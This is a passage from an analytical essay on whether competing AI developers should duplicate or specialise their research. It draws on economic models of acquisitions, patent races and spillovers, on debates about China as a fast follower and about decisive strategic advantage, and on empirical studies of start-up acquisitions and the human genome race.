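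Their profit formulas explain the pull towards duplication. If the incumbent's product has a quality of 1 and a successful start-up's has a quality of 1.5, the firms earn the following profits, in suitable units:

| Result of the rival project | Start-up alone | Incumbent alone | Combined firm | Gain from the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 16 | 1 | 20.25 | 3.25 |
| Failure | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

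Without a purchase, success is worth 12 more to the start-up than failure. If the start-up gets half of the gain from a purchase, it ends up with 17.625 after success and 4.5 after failure, a difference of 13.125. The start-up therefore moves some of its budget into the incumbent's market.

The prospect of a sale shifts the start-up's effort towards the non-rival project if the new product's quality is more than 21/11, or about 1.91, times that of the incumbent's. A start-up with a quality of 1.95, for example, would take almost the whole market, so buying it removes little competition, and the purchase adds less after success than after failure. The model only allows qualities between 1 and 2, so the prospect of a sale draws the start-up towards the incumbent's market in most of the permitted range.

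With two or more incumbents, the prospect of a sale always increases work on the rival project, because a start-up that only matches the existing product no longer finds a buyer, so it has to succeed to gain anything from a sale. If the innovation is so good that the start-up can take over the whole market, the prospect of a sale always reduces work on the rival project.

This supports the case for duplication, but it omits an important feature of the choice between A and B. The incumbent has no special use for the non-rival project, which adds nothing to the gain from a purchase, whereas the leader needs B to complete its system. In the numerical example, the prospect of a sale raises the reward for success in the incumbent's market by only about 9%, and the value of a missing key technology could easily outweigh that premium.

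The leader's response could further weaken the pull towards duplication. In *Start-up acquisitions, strategic R&D, and the entrant's and incumbent's direction of innovation*, the incumbent also chooses how to divide its research budget. Under some conditions, it expects to monopolise the contested market after buying the entrant and moves research there in advance. This lowers what the entrant can earn in that market and gives it a reason to leave. Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2023) found that this effect dominates if the entrant's bargaining power is below a certain level. A follower with little bargaining power may therefore specialise because the leader has made duplication unrewarding.

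### Why research fields become crowded

Developers can pursue the same research even if none of them is considering a sale. Rasmusen's chapter uses a simple model of a patent race to show how extreme this duplication can be. Three identical firms decide how much to spend on research. The firm that spends the most makes the discovery first and gets a patent worth V, while the others get nothing for what they spent.

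No fixed level of spending is safe, since a rival could win by spending slightly more. In equilibrium, each firm therefore picks its spending at random, and the probability that it spends x or less is √(x/V), where V is the value of the patent. Each firm spends V/3 on average, so the three together spend an average of V and expect no profit. They make the discovery sooner than a monopolist would, but the time saved doesn't justify the cost to society.

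That model has only one prize. A smaller example shows why a developer might pursue the same technology as a rival when another is available. Suppose one developer is attempting technology A with a 50% chance of success, and a second developer can make an independent attempt with the same chance. If both succeed, they share the reward equally.

The second attempt raises the chance that somebody develops A by 25 points, from 50% to 75%. The second developer has a 25% chance of succeeding alone and a 25% chance of succeeding along with the first, so on average it gets 37.5% of the reward. The extra 12.5 points come from the first developer, whose expected share falls from 50% to 37.5%.

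Suppose the second developer can now choose between A and another technology with the same reward, which nobody is working on and which it has a 30% chance of developing. Working on the other technology would add 30 percentage points to the chance of a discovery, while working on A would add only 25. The developer still chooses A, because it can expect 37.5% of the reward there and only 30% from the other technology. A crowded field is attractive partly because a newcomer can take some of the reward from those already there.

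If the two developers knew they would eventually share everything equally, this appeal would disappear. The second developer would get half of the total, and half of 30 is more than half of 25. Expected absorption therefore reduces crowding if the stakes are roughly equal. But if the winner takes everything and A improves the odds of winning, as in the table with q at 60%, each developer still has a reason to take from the other.

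Firms also neglect projects whose benefits go mostly to other people. In Dijk and colleagues' model, a start-up with no prospect of a sale puts more effort into the incumbent's market than consumers would prefer if its profit from the non-rival project is small relative to that project's benefit to consumers. With qualities of 1 and 1.5, this happens when the profit is below about 53% of the consumers' benefit. If the start-up expects a sale and has all the bargaining power, the threshold rises to about 63%, so too much effort goes into the contested market in more cases. With a very superior product, the threshold would fall instead. Dijk and colleagues state more generally in the 2024 journal version that acquisitions are likelier to improve the direction of research when the projects differ more in how much of their social value the firm can capture.

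Competition doesn't necessarily narrow research overall. Brunner and colleagues list two earlier models, Letina (2016) and Gilbert (2019), in which a merger between established firms reduces the diversity of their research. Rivals in such a race try a wider range of approaches than a merged firm would, though they may also duplicate more work.

This is compatible with the finding of Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel in the previous section, where a ban on buying start-ups increased duplication and never improved the chance of an innovation, because the timing is different. Firms that merge before they begin their research, like members of a joint venture, no longer have a motive to get ahead of each other. An entrant that sells only after finishing its research still wants to succeed, because it needs a successful result to sell. Developers that expect to be absorbed at some later date are in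 the same position as that entrant.

Brunner and colleagues find that spillovers and borrowing costs strengthen each other as reasons for firms to do research jointly. In their model, being able to sell a licence after a success gives separate firms more reason to innovate, so a joint venture improves on separate research in fewer cases.

### A second attempt as insurance

A second attempt at A is useful because the first may fail, though the comparison so far has mostly treated it as wasted effort. In the example of two 50% attempts, the second raised the chance of getting A by 25 percentage points, half as much as the first.

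The time lost to duplication depends on how likely each attempt is to fail. Suppose that the two developers will share their results, that the system they are building needs technologies A and B, and that each developer makes one attempt per round with a 50% chance of success. If both work on A until one of them succeeds and then both work on B, they have a 75% chance of success in each round. Each technology therefore takes 4/3 rounds on average, and the whole system takes about 2.67.

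If they begin with different technologies, there is a 25% chance that both succeed in the first round, a 50% chance that one does, and a 25% chance that neither does. After a single success both developers turn to the missing technology, which takes another 4/3 rounds on average. Let E be the expected number of rounds from the start. Then

E = 1 + ½ × 4/3 + ¼E

which gives about 2.22. Dividing the work saves one-sixth of the time. If every attempt were certain to succeed, dividing it would take one round instead of two and save half.

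If an attempt succeeds with probability p, dividing the work saves a fraction p/(4 − 2p) of the time, which is less than 3% when p is 10%. When attempts nearly always fail, two developers working on A seldom both succeed, so they seldom duplicate a result. The argument for dividing the work is therefore strong for technologies that mostly take known amounts of labour, such as the 60 units in the earlier example, and weak for those where each attempt is unlikely to succeed. In the second case, even a small advantage from holding A could outweigh the time lost to duplication.

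All this assumes that the two attempts are independent. If both developers use the same method, a flaw that makes one fail will probably make the other fail too. In the extreme case they always succeed or fail together, and the second attempt at A adds nothing to the 50% chance of the first. Working on the same technology throughout then takes four rounds on average. Starting with different technologies takes about 2.67 rounds, provided that success with A doesn't depend on success with B. That saves a third of the time, compared with a sixth when attempts at the same technology are independent.

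Brunner and colleagues' model is an example of this extreme, because every firm that tries the one correct project succeeds. A second firm on the same project therefore doesn't raise the chance of success, and a joint venture loses nothing by dropping the duplicates. Two laboratories trying to develop A are rarely so alike, but if both start from the same published design and their staff trained in the same places, the second attempt adds less than the 25 points in the example. Pursuing A in different ways would make it more likely that at least one of them succeeds.

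## The case that a developer will copy, wait or hold back

So far, both developers have worked at full capacity, and the prospect of absorption has only changed what they work on. It could also make them do less research, or hide the research they do. A developer that expects to lose its results without payment has little reason to produce them, and one that expects to receive its rival's results may see little reason to produce its own.

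### Absorption without payment

In the unequal race, the follower earned half of the months it saved the leader, which came to 4 for working on B and 2 for working on A. Suppose instead that at month 10 a state hands the follower's results, staff and computers to the leader and pays nothing. The follower's share is then zero whether it works on A or B, and it has already paid for ten months of research. Its only reason to work on B is that an early system might benefit everyone, including the follower.

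The follower loses less to theft, because it keeps its people and computers. If the leader stole the unfinished B at month 10, it would finish B 1.33 months sooner with the follower's team than without it, so the follower could still sell the team for half of that, 0.67. Had the follower worked on A, the leader would have found nothing worth stealing, and the follower would have earned 2 as before.

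Let r be the probability that the leader steals the follower's work before the two bargain. The follower does better by working on B if

4(1 − r) + 0.67r > 2

which holds as long as r is below 60%. If theft is likelier than that, the follower should copy what the leader already has.

A developer can protect itself in other ways, but these have drawbacks even if the absorption never happens. In the example of the two equal developers, each needs 24 months to finish alone.

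The precaution with the least downside is to do A before B. This doesn't delay the developer's own system, though it may mean duplicating the rival's work for a year. Once the developer has A, it can delay B only by leaving its researchers idle or giving them less useful work. Each month of this delays its system by a month, which is enough to lose the race against an equal rival. Delaying B also achieves little unless the developer expects the danger to pass or its security to improve.

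Secrecy lets the developer carry on with B. If security takes up a tenth of its capacity, it does 4.5 units of research a month instead of 5 and finishes almost three months late. It may also find B harder to sell. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, note that markets for information often fail because buyers can't judge what they are buying and sellers take advantage of this. A secretive developer also conceals which technology it has chosen, so its rival is more likely to choose the same one. Secrecy offers little protection against a government that can order the developer to open its files.

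The developer could instead put its effort into things that are hard to take. In the survey that Cohen and Levinthal use, laboratory managers rated six ways of protecting an innovation, which included being early, learning quickly from production, and good sales and service, as well as patents and secrecy. Unwritten knowledge is also harder for an outsider to absorb. A developer that spends a fifth of its capacity on such things finishes at month 30 instead of month 24, although revenue from the customers it wins may make up for some of the delay. If B depends so heavily on the developer's staff and machines that a thief can't use it, an honest buyer will also pay less for B unless the staff and machines are included.

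### Free-riding on the other developer

To free-ride is to benefit from others' work while contributing little. In the unequal race, the leader has A at month 10 and the follower will have B at month 15. A leader that expects to get a copy of B at month 15 seems to gain nothing by working on B in the meantime, because it would be doing 30 units of research that the copy makes redundant.

But the follower may have put off B because it expects the leader to steal it. If the leader waits until month 15, finds no B to take, and then starts on B itself, it finishes at month 25 instead of month 20. Both developers had a sensible reason to hold back, but as a result neither worked on B for a while.

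Economists usually study free-riding in research with a model from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. If firm 1 does x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's cost of making one unit of the product falls by

x₁ + βx₂

where β is the spillover, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, firm 1 gets nothing from its rival's research, and at 1 it benefits as much as if it had done the research itself. Research becomes more expensive the more of it a firm does: twice as much costs four times as much.

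Firm 1's output then depends on the research of both firms through the expression

(2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂

The second term is the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. This research lowers firm 1's own costs by β, which lets firm 1 sell more. It also lowers the rival's costs by 1, which makes the rival a tougher competitor. In this market a firm's own costs affect its output twice as strongly as its rival's costs do, so the net effect is 2β − 1. The rival's research therefore helps firm 1 if β is above one half and hurts it if β is below.

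Firms that choose their research jointly, while still competing for customers, take this effect on each other into account, whereas firms that choose separately ignore it. If β is above one half, joint firms do more research than separate ones, because each firm's research then benefits the other. If β is below one half, they do less, because they no longer pay for research that mainly takes customers from each other.

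The following table shows how much research each firm does in one such market. The most any customer would pay is 100 above the initial unit cost, and the model's other two constants are b = 1 and γ = 2. The last column is for firms that also set their output together, as merged firms would.

| Spillover β | Separate research | Joint research | Merged firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
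| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 26.1 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |

Separate firms do half as much research with a full spillover as with none. Each firm's costs fall by 28.6 either way, because with a full spillover it gets the other's 14.3 on top of its own. But joint research would have lowered their costs by 80.

Merged firms do the most research when spillovers are high because they keep more of the gain from it. They do more than separate firms once the spillover, β, exceeds about 0.41. The 1988 paper reversed one of its comparisons for small spillovers, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum. In the erratum, they also listed what determines the spillover. It is higher for general, early-stage research, which is harder to keep from rivals than specific development work, and it is 1 for integrated laboratories that communicate perfectly.

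In the model, the spillover rate β is the same in both directions, whereas a thief receives research without giving any away. If the leader receives everything the follower learns and nothing flows back, then in the same market the leader does 42.9 units of research and the follower does 7.1, compared with 28.6 each when nothing spills over. The follower cuts its research by three-quarters because so much of the benefit goes to its competitor. The leader does more because it sells more, which makes a given cost reduction worth more to it.

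The model therefore supports the idea that the victim will hold back, but not that the thief will. The thief in the model always gains from further research, whereas an AI developer needs B only once. Even then, a leader that expects to receive B still needs A, since B is useless without it. While A is unfinished, free-riding on B means concentrating on A, which is a form of specialisation. The leader has a reason to do nothing only when it expects to receive everything it still lacks.

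### Why copying takes research

The leader that rests from month 10 to month 15 assumes it can use B as soon as B arrives. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, reject this assumption. They argue that firms do research partly to produce results and partly to be able to learn from other people's. They call a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. This capacity depends on what the firm already knows, so a firm without its own research in a field can't simply use what its rivals find.

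A made-up formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer that has done x units of its own work on B can use a share x/(x + 20) of its rival's work, and the rival has finished all 60 units that B requires. A developer that has done no work on B can use none of its rival's. Its first unit of work gives it nearly four units in total, the one it did and almost three of the rival's that it now understands well enough to use. It must do about 26 units itself to have a working B, so copying saves it about 34 units of research rather than 60.

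A leader that has rested for five months receives B at month 15 and needs more than four months to make it work. If it has instead been working on B all along, it has done 30 units by month 15, more than the 26 it needs, so its system is complete immediately and the research that looked redundant has saved over four months.

This is why spillovers can encourage research, contrary to the usual result. The more there is to learn from a rival, the more a firm gains from being able to learn it. Cohen and Levinthal expect this incentive to be strongest where learning is hard, for example because a field moves fast or each finding builds on earlier ones. Both are reasonably true of AI.

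The evidence is mixed. Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 article used data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research when spillovers were larger, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance under one method of estimation. Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of how hard it was to learn from others, so they assumed it was harder in industries that relied more on basic than on applied science. *R&D/Returns Causality* reports that some firms are better at research than others and therefore do more of it. After allowing for such differences, it finds that a firm's research spending has no effect on its ability to benefit from spillovers. If that is right, a leader that is already good at copying could cut its own research without losing that ability.

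If absorptive capacity does depend on a firm's own research, effective spillovers are smaller than nominal ones. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) adds this dependence to a general version of the d'Aspremont and Jacquemin model. It defines the effective spillover as the value of one more unit of the rival's research divided by the value of one more unit of the firm's own. In one special case, two equal firms have a nominal spillover of 1, meaning that all research leaks, and a difficulty of learning of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each firm can then use 70% of its rival's research. One more unit from the rival is worth only 0.49, however, because the firm must spread its limited capacity over more material. One more unit of its own is worth 1.21, because it also helps the firm use the rival's research. The effective spillover is therefore about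 0.40, which is below one half, so joint research would no longer exceed separate research.

This problem affects complete specialisation as well as copying. A developer that expects to receive only the files for B should keep some researchers on B, even though they will duplicate part of the rival's work. It has less need to do so if it expects to get the rival's researchers too.

### China as a fast follower

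A country might let others go first if it thinks it can learn fast enough. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern attributed this strategy to China in a thread summarising remarks by the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu. Larks (2024) reposted the thread as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. According to the thread, Chinese science discourages daring research but does excellent follow-up work once the government has set a clear target, so China saw no need for a crash programme to build AGI. It would let American companies spend the money, then take the results and produce them more cheaply, as the Chinese carmaker BYD has done to Tesla.

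Gwern argued mainly against Americans who want to race. If the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, it shows everyone that AGI is possible and gives them something to borrow, steal or imitate. It then has to use sabotage, war or a treaty to stop others from catching up, or do nothing and let them. Gwern asked which of these the advocates of racing had in mind.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected that the thread misrepresented what Hsu had said, and quoted the transcript. In it, Hsu reports national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and stay abreast of developments in AI. The "quiet confidence" he found in Beijing and elsewhere was that American export controls wouldn't stop China. Hsu later clarified that Chinese institutions do pursue obvious breakthroughs, and that government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier. Another commenter complained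 that people rarely say what China would gain by "winning", which could mean anything from a larger economy to attacks on civilian infrastructure. The answer also matters to a follower, which can safely wait a year for a larger economy but perhaps not for protection against an attack.

Gwern has since repeated the challenge in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, using the Manhattan Project as a comparison. The United States continued that project after it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme, and its success ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* still describes China's strategy as "fast follow", but the plan it sets out begins with working hard to catch up in chip production. Like Hsu's account, it describes a country that is spending heavily so that it can follow, rather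 than saving money by waiting.

The made-up formula for learning suggests why a follower would spend so much. Suppose the weaker developer in the unequal race does nothing until the leader's system appears at month 20, then steals the files for both technologies. It still needs 26 units of work for each and does 4 a month, so it finishes at month 33. It does less than half as much research as it would have done without copying, but it finishes three months later, which is too slow for a fast follower.

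The follower does better if the technologies leak one at a time. If it starts when A leaks at month 10, it has a working A by the middle of month 17. If it then waits until B leaks at month 20, it finishes in the middle of month 27. If it works on B during those months instead, it finishes at about month 23, only three months behind the leader. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that firms do some of their basic research so that they can become a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance.

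### Hoarding or trading

The leader can slow such a follower down by keeping A secret until the whole system is complete, but then it can't trade A for B. If the two swap technologies at month 15, and each can use the other's work immediately, both have a complete system that month. If neither shares anything, the leader finishes at month 20 and the follower at month 30, so the leader finishes five months later than it would with a swap but has a ten-month lead.

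Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leading AI project could successfully hoard ideas even if progress was gradual and many projects shared in it. In his model, each project publishes or keeps the ideas it discovers, and can use everything public plus whatever it has kept. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to use, even though the rest of the world discovers far more. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough to dominate the world.

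The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that companies routinely pay to use each other's private ideas. He argued that a project that refused to sell its own would have less money than its competitors and so fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company could support a project for several years without sales, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind. Christiano remained doubtful about companies but agreed that a major state might pull ahead of the others. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could pay for a secretive project out of taxes on the growing economy.

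Another commenter pointed out that a company can often sell the use of an innovation while keeping the innovation secret, as Google does with its search engine. A leader could sell access to products based on A and use the money to buy B. This weakens the conflict between hoarding and earning money, although it won't help if the owner of B will accept only A in return.

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project that is 100 ideas ahead has a ten-month lead if its rival discovers ten ideas a month, but only a one-month lead if the rival discovers 100. He compares two projects to two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three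 seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research does for AI projects, the time between them shrinks. He concluded that a project that produced only a small part of overall progress would struggle to keep its lead, though he thought that producing 30% of the important research might be enough.

One reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". A lead can be small in time but large in level, as a growth model in Aghion and Jaravel (2015), *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, shows. An imitating country does no original research but closes half of its gap with the leading country every year. If the leader grows by 10% a year, the imitator settles at 83% of the leader's level, just under two years behind. If the leader doubles every year, the imitator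 settles at 33%, though it is only about 1.6 years behind. When progress is fast, a follower can therefore be close behind in time and still be much weaker when the two negotiate or fight.

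## Whether firms that expect to be bought choose different research

The examples so far assume that developers plan their research around the possibility of being absorbed. Most of the evidence on whether real firms do this comes from other industries, mainly drugs, software and electronics, where patents show what each firm was working on.

Even with good records, the effect of expecting to be bought is hard to isolate. If a large company buys a start-up that has developed something the company lacks, the founders may have planned the sale from the beginning, or the company may have looked at a hundred start-ups and picked the only one that happened to fit.

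### How much research firms do

*R&D and the Incentives from Merger and Acquisition Activity* (Phillips and Zhdanov, 2013) combines a model with tests on company data. In the model, small firms may innovate more when they can sell themselves to larger ones, and large firms may prefer to stay out of a research race with small firms because they can buy the result.

Suppose an innovation is worth 10 to a small firm, which has few customers, and 50 to a large one. If the small firm sells and they split the gain of 40 equally, the small firm receives 30, three times what it could earn alone, and the large firm keeps 20. If the large firm is sure the small one will succeed, it gains at most 30 from producing its own version, because it could have had 20 by buying. If it couldn't buy, its own version would be worth the full 50.

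In the tests, firms' research responded more strongly in industries with higher demand, more competition and more merger activity. This suggests that the prospect of a sale affects how much research firms do, but research budgets don't show what the money was spent on. A small firm that doubles its spending because it hopes to sell could be developing technology the buyer lacks or copying the buyer's main product.

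### Whether start-ups move towards their buyers

In *Competition, Entrepreneurship, and Innovation*, Wang studied the direction of research as well as the amount. She matched start-ups to patent records and to their founders' careers on LinkedIn. UCLA Anderson Review's *It’s a Startup — and Almost Certainly a Future Acquisition* reports that the sample included more than 1,900 entrepreneurs who founded high-technology firms between 1980 and 2010. They averaged more than eight patents each, compared with 1.4 for inventors in general.

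Wang measured how closely founders' patents matched those of likely buyers, by technology class and by how often one set cited the other. The match was closer where a few large companies dominated the market of potential buyers, and founders' patents there also received more citations. She argues that a dominant company gains more from an invention because it can apply it to its whole product line. She attributes between 5% and 16% of start-ups' innovation to the influence of the acquisition market, which was strongest in information technology and biotechnology.

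A rise of one standard deviation in the concentration of buyers also made an inventor 4% less likely to become an entrepreneur. Wang therefore had to correct for the inventors who never founded a company, and she used founders' earlier citation history to separate the influence of buyers from other causes. However, an inventor whose earlier patents drew on a large company's work might stay close to that company out of habit, and telling habit from planning takes a good deal of statistical modelling.

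Warg (2022), in *The Acquisition Option and Startup Innovations*, used a change in the law to avoid a similar problem. The sample covers venture-backed American start-ups founded after 1980, and Warg treated every listed US company in a standard database as a possible buyer. Only about 22% of the start-ups had a patent but about 55% had a trademark, so Warg compared the wording of both kinds of filing between each start-up and each possible buyer.

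Start-ups became more similar to companies around which there had been more acquisitions. When purchases of similar start-ups over the previous three years were one standard deviation higher, a start-up's new patents and trademarks were 2–4% more similar to that company's. Its whole portfolio was only 0.5–1% more similar, because most of it already existed. But a promising field attracts both start-ups and buyers, so this pattern could appear even if no founder had thought about selling.

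The change in the law gives better evidence. US states began to allow their pension funds to invest in venture capital at different times. Local start-ups could then raise money more easily and needed a buyer less. Their trademarks became about 2% less similar to those of possible buyers, and their patents about 4.5% less similar, compared with start-ups in the same industry in states that hadn't changed the rule. If founders had only been following demand, the extra money should have moved them closer to the large companies, or at least not further away.

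This implies that an AI follower that is running out of cash has more reason to fit its research to the leader than one that can easily pay for its own computers.

Neither study can show whether the start-ups specialised or duplicated their buyers' work. A start-up that makes a missing part for a buyer's product may file in the same patent classes, and use many of the same words, as one that copies the product. Warg acknowledges that similarity would be high whether buyers wanted complementary technology or wanted to remove a competitor. The studies show that founders make their work more like their buyers', but finding out which kind of research a sale rewards requires looking at what buyers choose.

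### Whether buyers want a missing part or a copy

In *Corporate Innovations and Mergers and Acquisitions*, Bena and Li (2014) studied American mergers from 1984 to 2006. The buyers tended to have large patent portfolios and low research spending. The companies they bought tended to spend heavily on research but have slow growth in patents.

To find out why particular pairs of companies merge, Bena and Li compared real mergers with imaginary ones. They created the imaginary mergers by replacing one or both companies in a real deal with another from the same industry that had similar sales and had not taken part in any merger in the sample. They checked whether the two companies' patents fell into the same technology classes, built on the same earlier patents, or cited each other. In a 2011 draft, they found some overlap in 242 of 942 real deals and very little in the 2,532 imaginary ones.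 Only 450 of the real deals had patents on both sides, so there was little to compare in the rest.

Bena and Li's published paper reports that overlapping technology made a merger more likely, but that this effect was weaker when the two companies also sold overlapping products. This fits a buyer that wants related knowledge it can put to a new use. Their example is the 2000 merger of Pharmacia & Upjohn with Monsanto. Both companies made prescription drugs, but for different kinds of illness. Monsanto had the technology behind its successful drug Celebrex, and Pharmacia & Upjohn had expertise in large proteins that Monsanto hadn't used in its own small-molecule drugs.

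They also compared innovation after completed mergers with innovation after bids that had collapsed for reasons unrelated to research. Among companies with overlapping technology, those that merged went on to innovate more, as one would expect if a firm needs absorptive capacity to use another's work. The 2011 draft also suggests that a buyer familiar with the seller's field can judge the seller's value more accurately. A follower that moved into a field the leader knew nothing about might therefore find B hard to sell, even if the leader needed it.

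Buyers of individual drugs behaved differently. Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any sale, and found that a purchase was almost four times as likely when the project overlapped with one of the buyer's drugs. They counted a project as overlapping only if it treated the same kind of condition by the same mechanism, which makes it much closer to a second copy of A than to a missing B.

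After a sale, drug projects were 23.4% less likely to have continued development if the buyer had a similar drug than if it didn't. Before the sale, the two groups had looked alike. The drug company Questcor, for instance, had a monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and didn't develop it.

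Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for why buyers dropped overlapping projects. The pattern held even when the acquired company had only one drug, so it can't be explained just by buyers keeping the best of several projects. Buyers don't seem to have wanted the scientists either, since only 22% of the inventors ended up working for them, and those who did didn't become more productive. The buyers' later drugs also didn't chemically resemble the ones they had dropped. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below the value at which US law requires companies to report a purchase to the authorities.

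A start-up whose drug disappears in this way has still been paid, as in the theory of entry for buyout. But the study covers what buyers did with the drugs and doesn't establish why anyone began developing them. A founder may have chosen a drug because the science looked promising and learned only years later that a competitor would pay to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues say such purchases may encourage companies to start new projects while distorting the direction of their research, and they don't determine the overall effect on society.

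The two sets of results are compatible. Bena and Li found that shared technology has less effect on whether companies merge when they already compete. They did not find that competitors avoid merging. They also studied purchases of whole listed companies, whereas a single drug can be bought and shelved fairly cheaply. The same leader could buy one follower to get a part it lacks and another to stop it from competing.

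Evidence on purchases of AI companies is thinner. *When AI Know-How Becomes a Growth Option*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises a study of listed American firms from 2004 to 2015. Firms whose patents were more heavily in AI were more likely to buy AI companies. The companies they bought tended to spend less on research relative to sales, regularly turn their ideas into products, and share products or customers with the buyer. Buyers with little AI experience were more likely to choose companies with heavy research spending, few finished products and little in common with their own business.

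This is discouraging for a follower that works on B, because a leading AI developer is about as experienced as a buyer can be. If it shares other experienced buyers' preferences, it will prefer a company with paying customers, and B earns nothing until the whole system exists. But the data end in 2015, before transformers. The example of an experienced buyer in the Journal of Management Studies is a cloud company that buys ready-made fraud-detection software for the banks it already serves, which adds a feature to a working product. A buyer might be far more willing to accept unfinished research if it could not build any product without that research.

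### What a specialist is paid

A follower also has to consider its share of the gain from a sale. Masclans (2025), in *Science, Startups, and the Problem of Value Capture*, estimated this share for start-ups from the price the buyer paid and the change in the buyer's share price, adjusted for other market movements. Start-ups based on scientific research received 46 cents of each dollar of value the acquisition created, compared with 61 cents in the comparison group. Masclans links the low share to having few potential buyers and weak alternatives to selling. A developer with only B and one possible buyer would also face both problems.

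Specialising can still be the better choice when it brings the follower a smaller share of the gain. In the unequal race, the follower saved the leader eight months by working on B and four by working on A. If it received 46% of the gain from B and 61% from A, its share would be worth about 3.7 months for specialising and 2.4 for duplicating. Its share for B would have to fall below about 31% before working on A became the better choice. Masclans's estimates are preliminary and come from start-ups rather than AI developers, but the gap between the shares in them is much smaller than the gap needed to reverse the result.

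### Using a rival's results during the race

In these studies, firms sell their work to each other. In the race to sequence the human genome, one side used the other's results while both were still competing. The publicly funded Human Genome Project was aiming to finish in 2005. Celera Genomics, a company set up in 1998, promised to finish in three years.

The public project divided the genome into large pieces whose positions it had mapped, then sequenced each piece. Celera instead broke up the whole genome at once, read millions of short fragments, and relied on software to put them back in order. The public project released its data within a day, so Celera could use them, but Celera gave only subscribers access to its own data until it published.

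Celera had planned to read each part of the genome about ten times, but it had averaged about five by the time Venter and colleagues published its result in *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001). They cut the public sequence into 550-letter pieces and added these to Celera's data, which brought the average to about eight.

In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), objected that Celera had neither produced an independent sequence nor properly tested its method. They argued that the pieces of public data overlapped so regularly that software could rebuild nearly all of the public project's assembly from them. They also argued that Celera had relied mainly on public maps and sequences to place its results on the chromosomes.

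Celera's scientists rejected this in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (Myers and colleagues, 2002). *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail and colleagues, 2004) gave a more direct answer by presenting an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own data alone. That assembly supports the claim that Celera's method could work, but it doesn't make the sequence published in 2001 independent of the public data.

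Both timetables became shorter. After Celera's announcement, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and later moved its rough draft up to 2000. Celera could stop sequencing at about half the planned depth. The two announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001, and the public project finished its more complete version in 2003. Better sequencing machines helped both sides, so competition and shared data don't fully explain the shorter timetables.

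Celera's behaviour resembles copying, but it also did a great deal of its own research. The public project kept going even though a competitor was using its work, which is unsurprising because its scientists wanted to make the sequence freely available. An AI company that hoped to sell its results would have had more reason to stop publishing.

### From start-ups to AI developers

The findings favour different answers, and each rests on conditions that may not hold for AI.

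| Evidence | Answer it favours | Main doubt when applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Zhdanov | The leader holds back and buys, while the follower does more | A leader may not be able to count on buying a large rival |
| Wang and Warg | Fitting research to the buyer, by either specialising or duplicating | A well-funded developer has less need of a buyer |
| Bena and Li | Specialising in a field the buyer understands | Patents record little of what AI developers keep secret |
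| Cunningham and colleagues | Duplicating, if the leader has profits to protect | One drug is easier to shut down than a whole laboratory |
| Journal of Management Studies | Staying close to the leader's products, which may mean duplicating | The buyers were not missing a key technology |
| Masclans | Specialising pays less of the gain, but may still pay more in total | The follower may have only one possible buyer |
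| Celera | Copying while continuing one's own research | The public project wanted others to use its data |

A small drug company resembles an AI follower in some ways. It may have a promising result but lack the money to finish the work or sell the product, and a larger company can supply that money. But a patent lets the small company show its drug to a buyer without giving it away, whereas an AI developer that explains B may give away most of what it has to sell.

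A software start-up is closer to a frontier AI developer in subject but further from it in size. Several large companies could often use the start-up's work, and its founders may have had a sale in mind from the start. A frontier developer has its own customers and investors and may expect to win, and few companies could afford to buy it. None of the start-up studies covers a seller that might just as easily have been the buyer, or one that expected a government or a thief to take its work.

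The measured effects on research direction are also modest, at a few per cent in Warg's data and at most 16% in Wang's. An effect of that size could determine whether a developer does A or B first if it loses nothing by choosing either order. It would probably not persuade a developer to postpone A if its customers were already waiting for A.

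## Whether one AI developer can use another's results

When the leader absorbed the follower at month 10, the leader had A, and the follower had done 40 of the 60 units of work that B needs. In the example, the leader could use all 40 units immediately. In reality, the follower may have been building B for different computers, or the two people who understand the work may have left.

Suppose the leader can use only a fraction t of the follower's work on B, and combining the two developers stops all research for k months. The joint team then has 60 − 40t units left to do and does 10 a month, so the system arrives at month

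10 + k + (60 − 40t)/10 = 16 − 4t + k

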